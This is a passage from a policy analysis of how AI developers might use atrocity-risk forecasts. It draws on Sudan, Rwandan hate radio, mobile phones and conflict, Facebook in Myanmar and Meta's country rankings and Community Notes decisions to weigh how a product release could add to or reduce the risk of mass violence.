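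Britain's position is less clear. Ferguson told the International Development Committee that the directorate responsible for atrocity prevention was merging seven departments into four. She said she feared for the specialist team, which had about 25 people at the committee's last count. Asked whether that number would rise or fall, the FCDO said the old and new structures were not comparable. ICAI reports that staffing on Sudan has increased. Matthew Smith of Fortify Rights, which investigates atrocities in Myanmar, told the same hearing that his organisation had lost considerable funding.

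A developer that relies on free forecasts should therefore check each year whether the data behind them are still being collected. It could also help fund this work, but the Yale lab gave up government money so it could warn freely, and a forecaster funded by an AI company might face similar pressure when a warning threatened a launch. Giving the money through an independent fund with no say over what the forecasters publish would reduce that risk.

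### A company deciding about its own product

El Fasher is strong evidence against assuming the argument's fifth premise, that a warning will change what the developer does. The British government received an unusually precise forecast, repeated for more than two years, but no rule obliged anyone to act on it. A developer that subscribes to a forecasting service without first deciding what it would change in response to a bad forecast could easily end up in the same position, with staff reading the reports, asking for more evidence and launching on schedule.

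A company can arguably act on a warning much more easily than the Security Council can. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians that the other 14 members supported. No outsider can veto a company's decision to delay a voice-cloning tool or tighten a filter. The company needs no troops or ally's consent, can reverse the decision the following month, and is trying to limit the effect of its own product rather than end a war.

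This reply is right about the Security Council but less convincing about Britain. No other country could have stopped the foreign secretary from making a statement about Zamzam, or the FCDO from choosing a different option in 2024. Raymond says Britain held back to protect a valuable relationship, and companies have valuable relationships too. OpenAI, for example, announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in 2025, so a warning that implicated the UAE could be as awkward for OpenAI as for a foreign ministry. Facebook was also free to act alone when activists warned it about hate speech in Myanmar, but it was slow to act.

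A company has the advantage of being able to bind itself easily. It could write down which events or changes in a forecast trigger a review, who must decide and by when, and which safeguards engineers will have ready. MPs suggested a similar "duty to consider" for the FCDO, under which a serious warning from staff at any level would have to reach a minister. Chapman thought it could be good if used judiciously. Such a duty would prevent a warning from stopping with junior staff and leave a record of who decided to go ahead with a launch, though it would not force a company to delay one.

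## How an AI system could change the risk of atrocities

Deciding in advance how to respond to a worse forecast only helps if the product can affect the danger. A country can be close to mass violence for reasons that no AI system affects, such as a split in its army. The argument's second premise is that releasing a system can change the risk, and that the size of the change depends on the place. The evidence for this is more limited than the evidence on forecasting, and the best studies are about radio and mobile phones.

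### Existing risk and added risk

The added risk from releasing an AI system is the amount by which the release changes a country's existing risk of atrocities. If a release multiplied that risk by the same factor everywhere, it would add the most risk in the countries that forecasters rank highest. The rankings can't show whether releases have this effect. The Early Warning Project warns that its model "is not causal", according to The Wire.

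The risk "without the release" includes the risk from rival AI systems that people in the country can already use. If those systems do the same things as the new one, releasing it adds almost no risk, however dangerous the technology is as a whole. The first system that can clone a voice in Amharic could add much more. But every developer can point to its rivals to argue that its own release adds little, and ten releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot.

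The effect might also depend on how many people use the system. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in early 2026. The table shows some of the countries in the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 top 30, ranked by that share. Microsoft has no figure for Yemen, so the ranking by use covers 29 countries.

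| Country | Rank by risk of mass killing | Share who use AI | Rank by use, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 21 | 20.1% | 1 |
| India | 4 | 17.6% | 2 |
| Turkey | 25 | 17.4% | 3 |
| China | 27 | 16.4% | 4 |
| Indonesia | 12 | 14.1% | 5 |
| Myanmar | 1 | 10.0% | 16 |
| Chad | 2 | 8.7% | 18 (tied) |
| Sudan | 3 | 7.6% | 23 (tied) |
| Cambodia | 16 | 5.7% | 29 |

India stays near the top, but Myanmar, Chad and Sudan fall a long way. The figures for Chad and Sudan are probably not measurements, though, because Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft gives countries with too little data the average for their region. Sudan, which is at war, has the same figure as Tanzania and Uganda. Fifteen of the 29 countries have the same figure as at least two of their neighbours.

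The share of working-age people who use AI also differs from the number of users. India has roughly a billion people of working age, so 17.6% is more than 170 million users, while Chad probably has fewer than a million users. The number matters more if one skilled propagandist is enough to do harm, because a larger group is more likely to include one. If the harm comes from many people in a community relying on the same faulty answers, the share matters more.

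An AI system's effect on the risk of atrocities plausibly depends on how widely people use it multiplied by the country's existing risk. Use alone can't determine the effect. Nearly half of working-age Norwegians use AI, and that is unlikely to cause a massacre in a country where nobody is preparing one. The next table compares two countries. One has a 5% risk a year, typical of the top 30, and 8% of its adults use the system. The other has a 0.6% risk, typical of the rest, and 40% of its adults use it. All the effect sizes are invented.

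| Assumption about the release | Added risk at 5%, few users | Added risk at 0.6%, many users |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the risk by 1.05 everywhere | 0.25 points | 0.03 points |
| Adds 0.002 points for each 1% of adults who use it | 0.016 points | 0.08 points |
| Raises the existing risk by 0.25% of its value for each 1% of adults who use it | 0.10 points | 0.06 points |

If the third assumption is right, a developer that looked only at the forecast would think the release added eight times as much risk in the first country as in the second, when it added less than twice as much. The forecast would still be useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the order of the countries on it would depend on how the system causes harm.

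### Propaganda, fabricated events and doubts about real evidence

Factor 7 of the UN Framework lists inflammatory propaganda as a sign of preparation, and generative AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, voice and translate. Heller's Just Security article describes several campaigns. In Mali in January 2022, videos with what sounded like computer-generated voiceovers discussed domestic politics and the French military presence. In Burkina Faso, after the army seized power, researchers found AI-generated avatars posing as pan-Africanists and Americans who supported the new government. In Venezuela, AI-generated newsreaders presented government propaganda in hundreds of videos.

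Burkina Faso and Mali rank 5th and 17th on the current list, so people are already using these tools for propaganda aimed at high-risk countries. But the videos promoted governments or attacked foreign powers. Heller does not describe any that called for killing a group, and she does not estimate how many viewers they persuaded. The makers may also have been outside the country they targeted, in which case restricting the tool there would have made no difference.

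A tool that writes and narrates propaganda would also be most useful to people who lack other means of spreading it. A small militia or a few activists abroad would gain more from it than the extremists in Rwanda, who had their own radio station.

Fabricated events are closer to what the Framework calls triggering factors (factor 8). Heller describes the "compositional deepfake", an idea from Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, in which a propagandist makes several fake recordings and dates them to fit between real events. One might seem to show a minority leader ordering weapons, and another the weapons arriving. When the propagandist then stages or invents an attack, the audience already has an explanation for it. Heller gives no example of anyone using the full technique, but propagandists have told this kind of story before. Rwanda's hate radio often reported rebel atrocities and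 Tutsi conspiracies, and presented killing Tutsis as self-defence.

People can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a problem for which the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". Heller says that parties in court have already challenged real evidence of grave abuses as AI-generated. This problem is relevant to factor 2, a record of serious violations, which covers denial and impunity. It affects the risk indirectly. Commanders may feel safer if they think they can deny what a video shows, and officials reluctant to act gain another reason to ask for more evidence, as British officials often did over Sudan.

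A general can dismiss a real video as fake even in a country where an AI video product has never been available, because people know that such products exist. This "liar's dividend" is therefore a reason for worldwide measures, such as standards for recording where an image came from, but gives little reason to treat one country differently from another.

### What hate radio did in Rwanda

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) gives the most careful estimate of how propaganda affects mass killing. It studies Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which called for the extermination of the Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and uses the country's hills to isolate the broadcasts' effect. A hill between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, and which villages lie behind a hill is largely chance. If villages with better reception also had more killing, the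 broadcasts are the likely reason.

He calculated each village's reception from the terrain and the position of the transmitters. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted, about 77,000 for militia violence and 432,000 for less organised violence. An increase of one standard deviation in reception, a fairly ordinary difference between villages, was associated with 12–13% more participation. Reception of another station, which did not urge people to commit genocide, had no effect.

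Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. These include about 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. Only 6,000 of those 22,000 took part because their own village had reception, while the other 16,000 did so because neighbouring villages had it. He suggests that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then went to nearby villages and recruited people in person.

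In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. He points out that killing took place across the country, while the signal of the radio station RTLM probably did not reach all of it. Most of the killing happened in April, but the most virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered a question about radio said it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. They most often said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

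Straus concluded that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by coordinating elites and encouraging a small number of especially violent people. He took much the same view in a later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. A man recruited by a militia leader from the next village could truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, even if it had influenced the leader. Both researchers think that recruitment happened mostly in person, and a 10% share is compatible with "marginal but real". Straus's evidence on the signal is also weaker than Yanagizawa-Drott's, because Straus did not know the signal's exact range and had to compare several guesses.

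Danning (2018) raises a different objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that being able to receive a station is a poor measure of listening to it. Reception was poor almost everywhere. The signal covered a tenth or less of the area in half the villages, and at least half the area in only 104 of 1,065. Danning also found that including reception in Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not help it predict violence in villages that were not used to fit it. This weakens the case for a large effect but does not rule out a small one. A factor that causes 10% of participation may improve predictions too little to notice, particularly when local politics explains much of the rest.

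The 10% figure is probably a high estimate for the effect of AI-generated propaganda. RTLM was the country's most popular station, it had government backing, and radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. A stream of AI-generated posts would usually have none of these advantages. But the effect of AI could exceed 10%, because an AI system can hold a conversation and adapt its arguments to one person, which a radio station can't.

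The estimate also measures how many people took part, not whether the genocide would have happened without RTLM. Releasing an AI system could make the killing worse without changing the probability of an onset, and an assessor who considers only that probability would miss this. At least 500,000 people died in Rwanda, so if deaths had fallen in line with participation, a 10% reduction in participation would have meant at least 50,000 fewer deaths.

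Earlier research gives some support to the idea that propaganda multiplies existing risk. Danning cites a study of Nazi radio by Adena and colleagues, which found that broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. If AI-generated incitement works similarly, it will do the most harm where hostility is already strong.

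### Surveillance and the selection of victims

The best-documented misuse of AI is tracking victims, the capacity that D'Alessandra and Gildea wanted to add to factor 5. *The Relationship between Digital Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2024) describes how Chinese authorities combine facial recognition cameras, compulsory collection of biometric data, checkpoints and informants to control the Uyghurs. They also use facial recognition to catch North Korean refugees, whom they send back to face imprisonment, torture or execution. According to the Stimson Center, the authorities in Myanmar have used surveillance drones and software that breaks into phones and computers.

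A general-purpose model could take over the office work that these tools need, though few of the tools resemble a chatbot. The informant who warned Dallaire in 1994 had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, which then required many people to go from door to door. A few staff could do part of that work with a model that can read scanned documents, match names across databases and summarise intercepted messages in the local language.

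The Israeli army's use of an AI system called the Gospel shows how AI can speed up the selection of military targets. The Global Centre links the army's greater capacity to strike to the very high number of civilian casualties in Gaza, although the system's stated purpose includes reducing civilian harm. This disagreement is partly about how commanders used the extra targets, so testing the system's accuracy would not settle it.

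A single customer, such as an interior ministry, is enough to cause this kind of harm, so the number of users in a country is irrelevant. A developer would learn more from asking who is buying the system, what records the buyer holds and whether a court can stop the buyer.

Records collected to protect civilians can also endanger them. The Kivu Security Tracker, a project that recorded atrocities in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, accidentally published sensitive information about up to 8,000 people, including activists and survivors of sexual assault. AI did not cause the leak, but an aid worker who pastes interview notes into an AI assistant creates another copy of the same kind of information. A careful assessor would find out where that copy goes.

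### Organising by mobile phone

AI could also help an armed group with planning, logistics and recruitment, which indicator 5.3 covers. Mobile phones are the nearest precedent, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about their effects.

In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage with records of organised violence. They adjusted for other differences between places, followed the squares over three years, and used the quality of phone regulation to separate the effect of coverage from other causes. With all three methods, coverage appeared to make violence more likely. They argue that phones let rebel leaders check that members are doing their share and let scattered units act at the same time.

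In Iraq, phones had the opposite effect. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, used records of when a phone company switched on its towers between 2004 and 2009. Attacks fell by about 40% of their average level in areas that gained coverage for the first time, but did not fall around towers that only added capacity where people already had a signal. This makes it more likely that coverage caused the change. Shapiro and Weidmann favour the explanation that civilians could now report insurgents without being seen, and that American and Iraqi forces could track insurgents' calls.

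Shapiro and Weidmann also think the real effect in Africa is probably smaller than the reported one, though not necessarily zero. The introduction of phone coverage there was followed by an increase of only 0.5 to 1 percentage points in the chance of a recorded conflict event the next year. Some of that increase may only reflect better reporting, because journalists are more likely to hear about an attack in a place with phones.

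Both findings could be right. Shapiro and Siegel argue in *Coordination and security* that phones help rebels coordinate but also help those on the government's side, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Many African governments had little ability to use tips or intercepted calls, while the forces in Iraq had a great deal. Danning mentions another study by Bergren and Bailard that linked phones to less violence in Myanmar.

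These studies count attacks and clashes, mostly involving rebels, so they can be misleading about the risk of massacres. If a government plans to kill civilians, tips and intercepted calls help it do so. Phones made Iraq less violent by helping soldiers find insurgents, but soldiers in another country could use them to find and attack members of a minority. For the risk of massacres, which side can make better use of phones or AI matters more than their average effect.

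### Languages with little training data

Weak safeguards in some languages could make several of these harms worse. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely by giving it examples. They have far more examples in English than in Hausa, and more staff who can check the model's English responses. Safeguards therefore tend to be less reliable in languages with little training data, including many spoken in high-risk countries.

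While a model writes a language poorly, it is less useful for propaganda, because text full of mistakes persuades few people. The risk may be highest after the model becomes fluent but before the developer has tested its safeguards in that language. A model can become fluent quickly and attract many new users. Microsoft reports that the share of South Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean.

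Tests of ability also leave out many languages. The benchmark that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages besides English, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Burmese, Amharic, Hausa or Pashto. It tests knowledge, so a high score would not show that a model refuses to write incitement.

Even a good translation can hide a threat. When Straus searched transcripts of the Rwandan radio station RTLM for inflammatory content, he counted the words "kill" and "exterminate", calls to be "vigilant" and to "defend" the nation, and *inyenzi* (cockroach), the station's word for Tutsis. A filter that translated each sentence into English and looked for obvious threats could easily pass an instruction to be vigilant about cockroaches, which a Rwandan listener in 1994 would have understood immediately. Developers need people who know the local slurs and euphemisms, which change as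 a crisis develops.

### How AI could protect people

The same abilities could lower the risk. The Global Centre describes how investigators used satellite images to confirm the location of political prison camps in North Korea, thought to hold 80,000 to 130,000 people in 2022. It expects AI to help by searching public sources and recognising damaged buildings or the movement of displaced people. Soon after war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, Sudanese human rights defenders used the internet to warn partners abroad about the danger in Darfur. Fast, cheap translation would help more people send such warnings, including those who speak only a local language.

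Documentation offers limited protection, though, as the fall of El Fasher showed. Better evidence may help convict perpetrators later, but it will prevent killing only if someone responds to it or the perpetrators fear prosecution.

A family deciding whether to flee needs to know which roads are open, where to find a clinic and whether a rumour of an attack is true. An AI system that could answer in their language might save lives without depending on a foreign government. It could also get people killed if it confidently recommended a road that fighters had closed that morning. Its usefulness in a war depends on recent local reports, which are hard to get, and on a working connection. Ethiopia's government has imposed at least 24 internet shutdowns since 2016, and one of them cut off about six million people in the north for two and a half years. Soldiers and officials often keep their own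 communications during a shutdown, so the protective uses of AI may be lost before the harmful ones.

Heller also sees a role for AI in quickly answering false claims with facts and in helping platforms find dangerous content. Events in Rwanda are a warning about the first use. Listeners trusted RTLM for news and were suspicious of the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported on the situation. Making a chatbot refuse all questions about a crisis would avoid some errors, but it might also send people to whoever was willing to answer.

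The evidence for these protective effects is about as weak as the evidence for the harms. Most of it describes what AI could do or has helped someone do, without showing that fewer people died. The best evidence that a communications technology can reduce violence comes from the phone towers in Iraq, which did so partly through surveillance.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

None of this research measures whether generative AI increases or reduces mass violence. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's April 2025 background paper still proposed studying the technology's impact. Someone may have tried to measure it since then, but mass killings are so rare that a modest effect would be almost impossible to detect.

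Suppose 2.35 countries had a new mass killing in an average year, as a base rate of 1.4% would imply. If AI raised the risk by 5% everywhere, the average would rise to 2.47, or one extra onset every eight or nine years. Chance alone makes the total for a decade vary by about five in either direction. Even if nothing else changed, it would take nearly 700 years for the extra onsets to exceed two standard deviations, a common test for telling a real effect from chance. If AI doubled the risk, the extra onsets would pass the same test within two years, though researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new war.

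The lack of a measured effect doesn't justify assuming that the effect is zero, or that it is any particular figure above zero. A developer that enters a risk multiplier of 1.05 is guessing. It would be more honest to give a range that includes a reduction in risk, and to say which mechanism accounts for most of that range. An AI system could plausibly raise the risk through surveillance and incitement, where there is evidence that technology has helped perpetrators, but nobody can yet say how much a particular release would add in a particular country.

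Researchers could measure some of the steps that lead to violence, because these are much more common than massacres. They could check how often a system produces incitement when asked for it in Burmese, how many people believe a fabricated recording, or whether hostile posts increase after a launch. If a developer introduced a feature in some regions before others, researchers could compare the regions, much as Shapiro and Weidmann compared areas before and after a phone tower came into use.

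Comparing places with earlier and later launches works only if the order of the launches has little to do with the danger in each place. Shapiro and Weidmann could not repeat their study in Afghanistan because the threat of violence had influenced where and when phone companies built their towers. A developer that launched last in the most dangerous places as a precaution would have the same difficulty telling whether the delay had helped.

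## What technology companies have done in countries at risk

The closest precedent for releasing an AI system in a country at high risk of atrocities is Facebook's arrival in Myanmar. The company expanded there, apparently without studying whether its service could contribute to violence. In 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook did not publish a human rights assessment of its effect on the country, or build a system for ranking countries by risk of violence, until afterwards.

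### Facebook in Myanmar before 2017

Around 2010 only about 1% of people in Myanmar had phones, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Within a few years Facebook had about 20 million users there. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) recounts that a UN fact-finding mission later found most of these users were new to the internet. Many did not know Facebook's rules, and incompatible Burmese fonts made hate speech harder to control.

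Facebook could easily have learned that Myanmar was at high risk of atrocities. The country was near the top of both Harff's watch list and the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list for 2011–15, when Facebook was growing quickly there.

People who knew the country also tried to warn the company. In July 2014 two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false rape accusation against a Muslim teashop owner spread on Facebook. In May 2015 David Madden, an entrepreneur working in Myanmar, said in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play a role in Myanmar like that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. Devex reported that Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president, told a conference after the violence that the company had had nobody on the ground in some of the highest-risk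 places.

### How much Facebook contributed to the violence

Myanmar's army used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. UN investigators examined 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. They concluded that coordinated campaigns had dehumanised the Rohingya and spread false stories about them before and during the army's attacks, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026).

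In its 2018 report, the fact-finding mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, told Gizmodo Australia that the company had been "largely passive" at the height of the violence. Facebook removed the army chief's account on the day the mission announced its findings, a year after the killings began.

It is much less clear how many people were killed or driven out because of Facebook. Time reported that in March 2018 the mission's chair spoke of the "determining role" of social media. In its report that August, the mission more carefully called the role "significant" and said that the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence needed independent examination. There seems to be no study of Facebook in Myanmar as careful as Yanagizawa-Drott's study of radio in Rwanda.

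A study of Facebook's effect on the massacres of Rohingya in Myanmar would be difficult, because soldiers under orders did much of the killing. Propaganda may have mattered less for recruiting them than for persuading the public to accept what they did. The army also had state newspapers and television, and the authorities had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades before most people in Myanmar had a phone. Facebook probably made the violence worse, but nobody can say whether the massacres would have happened without it.

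Because of the army's role, an assessment should also have looked for covert state propaganda. A commentary that Transcend republished argues that the army's years of such propaganda complicate the debate about Facebook's responsibility. Hiring more Burmese speakers to remove ordinary users' abusive posts would have helped, but the company also needed people who could recognise a state campaign behind pages that seemed unrelated to the army.

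Facebook commissioned its assessment from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights and sustainability, and published it in November 2018, too late to influence the launch. The company acknowledged at the same time that it had not done enough to keep its platform from contributing to violence. Opinio Juris called the assessment "anodyne" and suggested that newspapers had reported it as a confession partly because of Facebook's covering note.

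### How Meta ranks countries

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, began building specialist teams for countries in conflict in 2018. The six-monthly ranking that it described in 2021 uses three groups of indicators:

- **Long-term conditions**, such as human rights, social tensions and past violence. The data come from sources that include V-Dem, UCDP and ACLED as well as the Early Warning Project.
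- **The possible effect of Meta's products**, which depends partly on how many people use them and how fast that number is growing.
- **Current events**, such as elections, outbreaks of violence and the risk or occurrence of atrocity crimes.

The ranking therefore combines a country's existing risk with how widely people use the product, unlike the Early Warning Project's list. Meta hasn't published the formula or the list, so outsiders can't test the ranking as they can the academic forecasts.

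A high rank is meant to bring a country more preparation and more staff. In 2021 Meta said that its reviewers covered over 70 languages, 12 of them added that year, including Kirundi and Kinyarwanda. It also said that before elections and during unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, it showed posts to fewer people if its software rated them as likely to break its rules, while staff checked them. The reduction might be larger for a post rated 50% likely to be hate speech than for one rated 25% likely. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, Meta let people there lock their profiles.

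Meta has a Crisis Policy Protocol, an internal procedure for deciding when a crisis calls for different rules. The company wrote it on the advice of its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, and consulted more than 50 experts, according to Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023). Meta can also designate a place a "Temporary High-Risk Location" without declaring a crisis, which changes how it treats certain violent content there. Meta's *How we assess and prepare for global risks* (2024) lists other options, including limits on how many messages people can send and teams from across the company that respond to events in real time.

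### Why a high rank did not protect Ethiopia

Meta put Ethiopia in its highest-risk category in 2019, a year before war broke out in the northern region of Tigray. It did so even though fewer than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021).

Meta's safeguards did not keep up with the war in Tigray. In October 2021, almost a year after the war began, Meta listed the languages in which its software searched for hate speech in high-risk countries. The list included Amharic and Oromo but not Somali or Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. Meta had people who could review posts in those two missing languages, but they could check far fewer posts than software could.

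Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked that year showed that the company knew about the problem. An internal report from March 2021 warned that armed groups in Ethiopia were using Facebook to incite violence against ethnic minorities and that existing measures were not enough. Other documents described how Facebook had sorted countries into tiers for extra protection around elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, and most of the world was in the lowest, where staff would step in only if someone alerted them to a problem.

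In December 2021 the Oversight Board ruled on a Facebook post that accused Tigrayan civilians of helping to commit atrocities. The Board recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and unverified rumours in Ethiopia. As in Myanmar, the call for an assessment came after the killing had started.

Local groups also had trouble getting Meta's attention, even through the "Trusted Partner" channel it runs for them to report dangerous posts. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) found that partners in Ukraine usually had an answer within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Tigray could go unanswered for months. The faster responses in Ukraine suggest that Meta can answer quickly when it devotes enough staff to a country.

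Ethiopia is a warning for AI developers considering a country ranking. A high rank may change very little unless the company budgets in advance for software and staff for each of the country's languages. These cost much more than compiling the ranking, which is cheap because most of the data are free.

### After the policy changes of 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and focus its automated enforcement on illegal content and the most serious violations. The change also affected enforcement abroad. Human Rights Myanmar compares Meta's worldwide figures for the second half of 2024 and of 2025:

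| Type of content | Removals, second half of 2024 | Removals, second half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million | −88% |
| Hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million | −80% |

Some of the posts that Meta no longer removes are probably harmless, since the stated purpose was to make fewer mistakes. The figures don't separate harmless posts from dangerous ones, and Meta does not publish the figures by country.

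Human Rights Myanmar tested Facebook's content moderation between August 2025 and July 2026. It found 232 posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law, more than half of them about the Rohingya. After a month, 132 had disappeared. The group reported the other 100 through ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three. It removed 13 more after appeals, which left 84 posts online, or 36% of the original total. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, so it may have closed some automatically without reviewing them, though the group couldn't confirm this.

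The test shows that much of this content can stay online in a country that Meta has treated as high-risk for years. It does not show that the 2025 changes made Myanmar more dangerous, because nobody ran the same test before the changes, and the group chose the posts by searching for them, so they aren't a representative sample.

Meta has kept its country ranking through the policy changes. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* calls it the Integrity Country Prioritization Index and describes it as a twice-yearly process. But Meta's assessment of its own effects looks less current, because its human rights report for 2025 (Meta, 2026) still relies on a company-wide risk assessment from 2022, well before those changes.

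### Deciding where to launch Community Notes

Meta has also had to decide whether to withhold a product from some countries, a decision much like the one AI developers face. The product, Community Notes, lets users add context to misleading posts. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta introduced Community Notes in the United States in 2025, and that November asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out of a wider launch.

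In its request, Meta (2025) suggested several factors, including weak freedom of expression, censorship and low digital literacy. Armed conflict was not among them, although Meta said the list was illustrative.

The Board answered in March 2026 that Meta should not introduce Community Notes in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict. One reason was that notes could appear too late. Research on a similar system at X (formerly Twitter) found that they appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. Another reason was that the algorithm might give wrong results in a divided society. For example, two large ethnic groups might disagree about nearly everything except their dislike of a third. If both approve a false note about the third group, the algorithm could treat agreement based on shared prejudice as a sign of accuracy.

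The Oversight Board also told Meta to give more weight to harms the product might cause than to harms it might fail to prevent. Before the product was introduced in a repressive country, the Board wanted Meta to have testers attack the system to see whether a government could identify the people who write notes. It said Meta should read published country rankings alongside its own data and advice from people in each country. It did not criticise leaving countries out or using the rankings to help choose which ones.

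Meta had done little of this before the American launch. It told the Board that it had reviewed academic research on whether such notes were accurate and whether the public trusted them. It did not indicate that any of this research concerned human rights harms. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta agreed to implement the Board's main recommendation "in part". It said its work on at-risk countries already informs product launches and that it would consider the Board's criteria, but it did not commit to staying out of countries in conflict.

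### The UN Guiding Principles and heightened due diligence

Facebook had a standard to follow in Myanmar. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, before most people there were online. Under these voluntary principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and should try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products even when they have not contributed to them.

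Companies are supposed to do this through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying possible harms, acting on them, checking whether the action worked and reporting the results. They rank harms by likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Under the principles, companies should carry out heightened due diligence in areas of conflict, because severe abuses are more likely there.

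The most detailed guide for technology companies is *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022), from BSR and JustPeace Labs, a nonprofit that works on technology and conflict. It describes heightened due diligence as ordinary human rights due diligence plus "conflict sensitivity". A conflict-sensitive company studies the conflict, works out how its activities affect it, and tries to reduce the harm and increase any benefit.

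The guide has nine steps. A company writes a policy, trains staff across its departments, and decides which countries and events should trigger a closer look. It then analyses the conflict, assesses the harm its products could do, acts to reduce that harm, and reports on progress. The last two steps, consulting local people and working with other companies, continue throughout.

An ordinary human rights assessment can miss effects that are small for each person but large for the conflict. Easterday gives the example of a platform that enforces its rules strictly against one side and loosely against the other. Each deleted post does little harm, but over time the platform may shift power between the sides. The table compares the two approaches.

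| Question | Ordinary human rights assessment | With conflict sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could the product do? | It could violate people's rights | It could also strengthen one side, deepen a grievance or obstruct peace |
| Which places come first? | Those where harm is most severe and likely | Those with signs of atrocities or heavy loss of life, even if the company has few customers there |
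| How often should staff review the risk? | Regularly, and when conditions change significantly | At least every three months, and monthly or more often as a situation worsens |
| What could go wrong with a safeguard? | It could restrict other rights | It could also help one side or put local staff in danger |

The question about safeguards is especially useful for an AI developer. Easterday warns that removing violent videos can destroy evidence of war crimes, and that limiting access to a product may send people to a less scrupulous company. The guide suggests that when a company enters a country, it plan for a "responsible exit" and consider what would happen to vulnerable people who depend on the product.

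In *How Companies Can Help Prevent Mass Atrocities*, Creedon (2026) applies similar ideas to the period before atrocities begin. She recommends that companies watch for discriminatory laws, restrictions on civil society and changes in security forces' behavior, and decide in advance what would make them suspend business. Many companies had no such plan when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and their withdrawals were inconsistent and costly. She also points out the legal risk. In 2022, the cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty to supporting ISIS in Syria and paid $777.8 million.

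The BSR guide has weaknesses. Its criteria for a high-risk country include weak rule of law, undemocratic government and economic pressure from climate change, which together would cover a large part of the world. A company would then have to sort those countries by urgency, and the guide leaves much of that to the company's judgement. Google and Meta paid for the guide. There seems to be no study of whether companies that follow it do less harm. BSR itself said AI and other technologies needed more specific guidance.

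### What carries over to AI models

Much of what Meta and the guide describe would work for a chatbot. An AI developer could rank countries twice a year, with the number of people using the product as one factor, set up a crisis procedure, and give local groups a channel to report problems. These would all be additions to developers' existing safety frameworks.

The main difference between Facebook and an AI developer is what each can do once harmful content exists. Facebook stores posts and decides who sees them, so it can reduce a post's audience within minutes, delete it the next day, or change the ranking of every post in a country before an election. If someone makes a fake recording with an AI developer's system and then sends it over Telegram or plays it on the radio, the developer can close the person's account and adjust the system to refuse similar requests, but it can't recall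 the recording or limit who hears it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it also can't make people use the adjusted version.

AI developers also know less about where harm occurs. Meta can count how many people in a district saw a rumour, while an AI developer usually knows only that someone asked for it to be written. The request may come from abroad, as may have happened with some of the AI-generated propaganda about Mali and Burkina Faso. Counting users by country, as Meta's ranking does, would miss this. The developer may not deal with the user directly either. Easterday describes an AI component that another company builds into a product and sells to a government, which uses it to discriminate in criminal sentencing. Under the guide, the original developer is "linked" to the harm even if it did not know about the sale.

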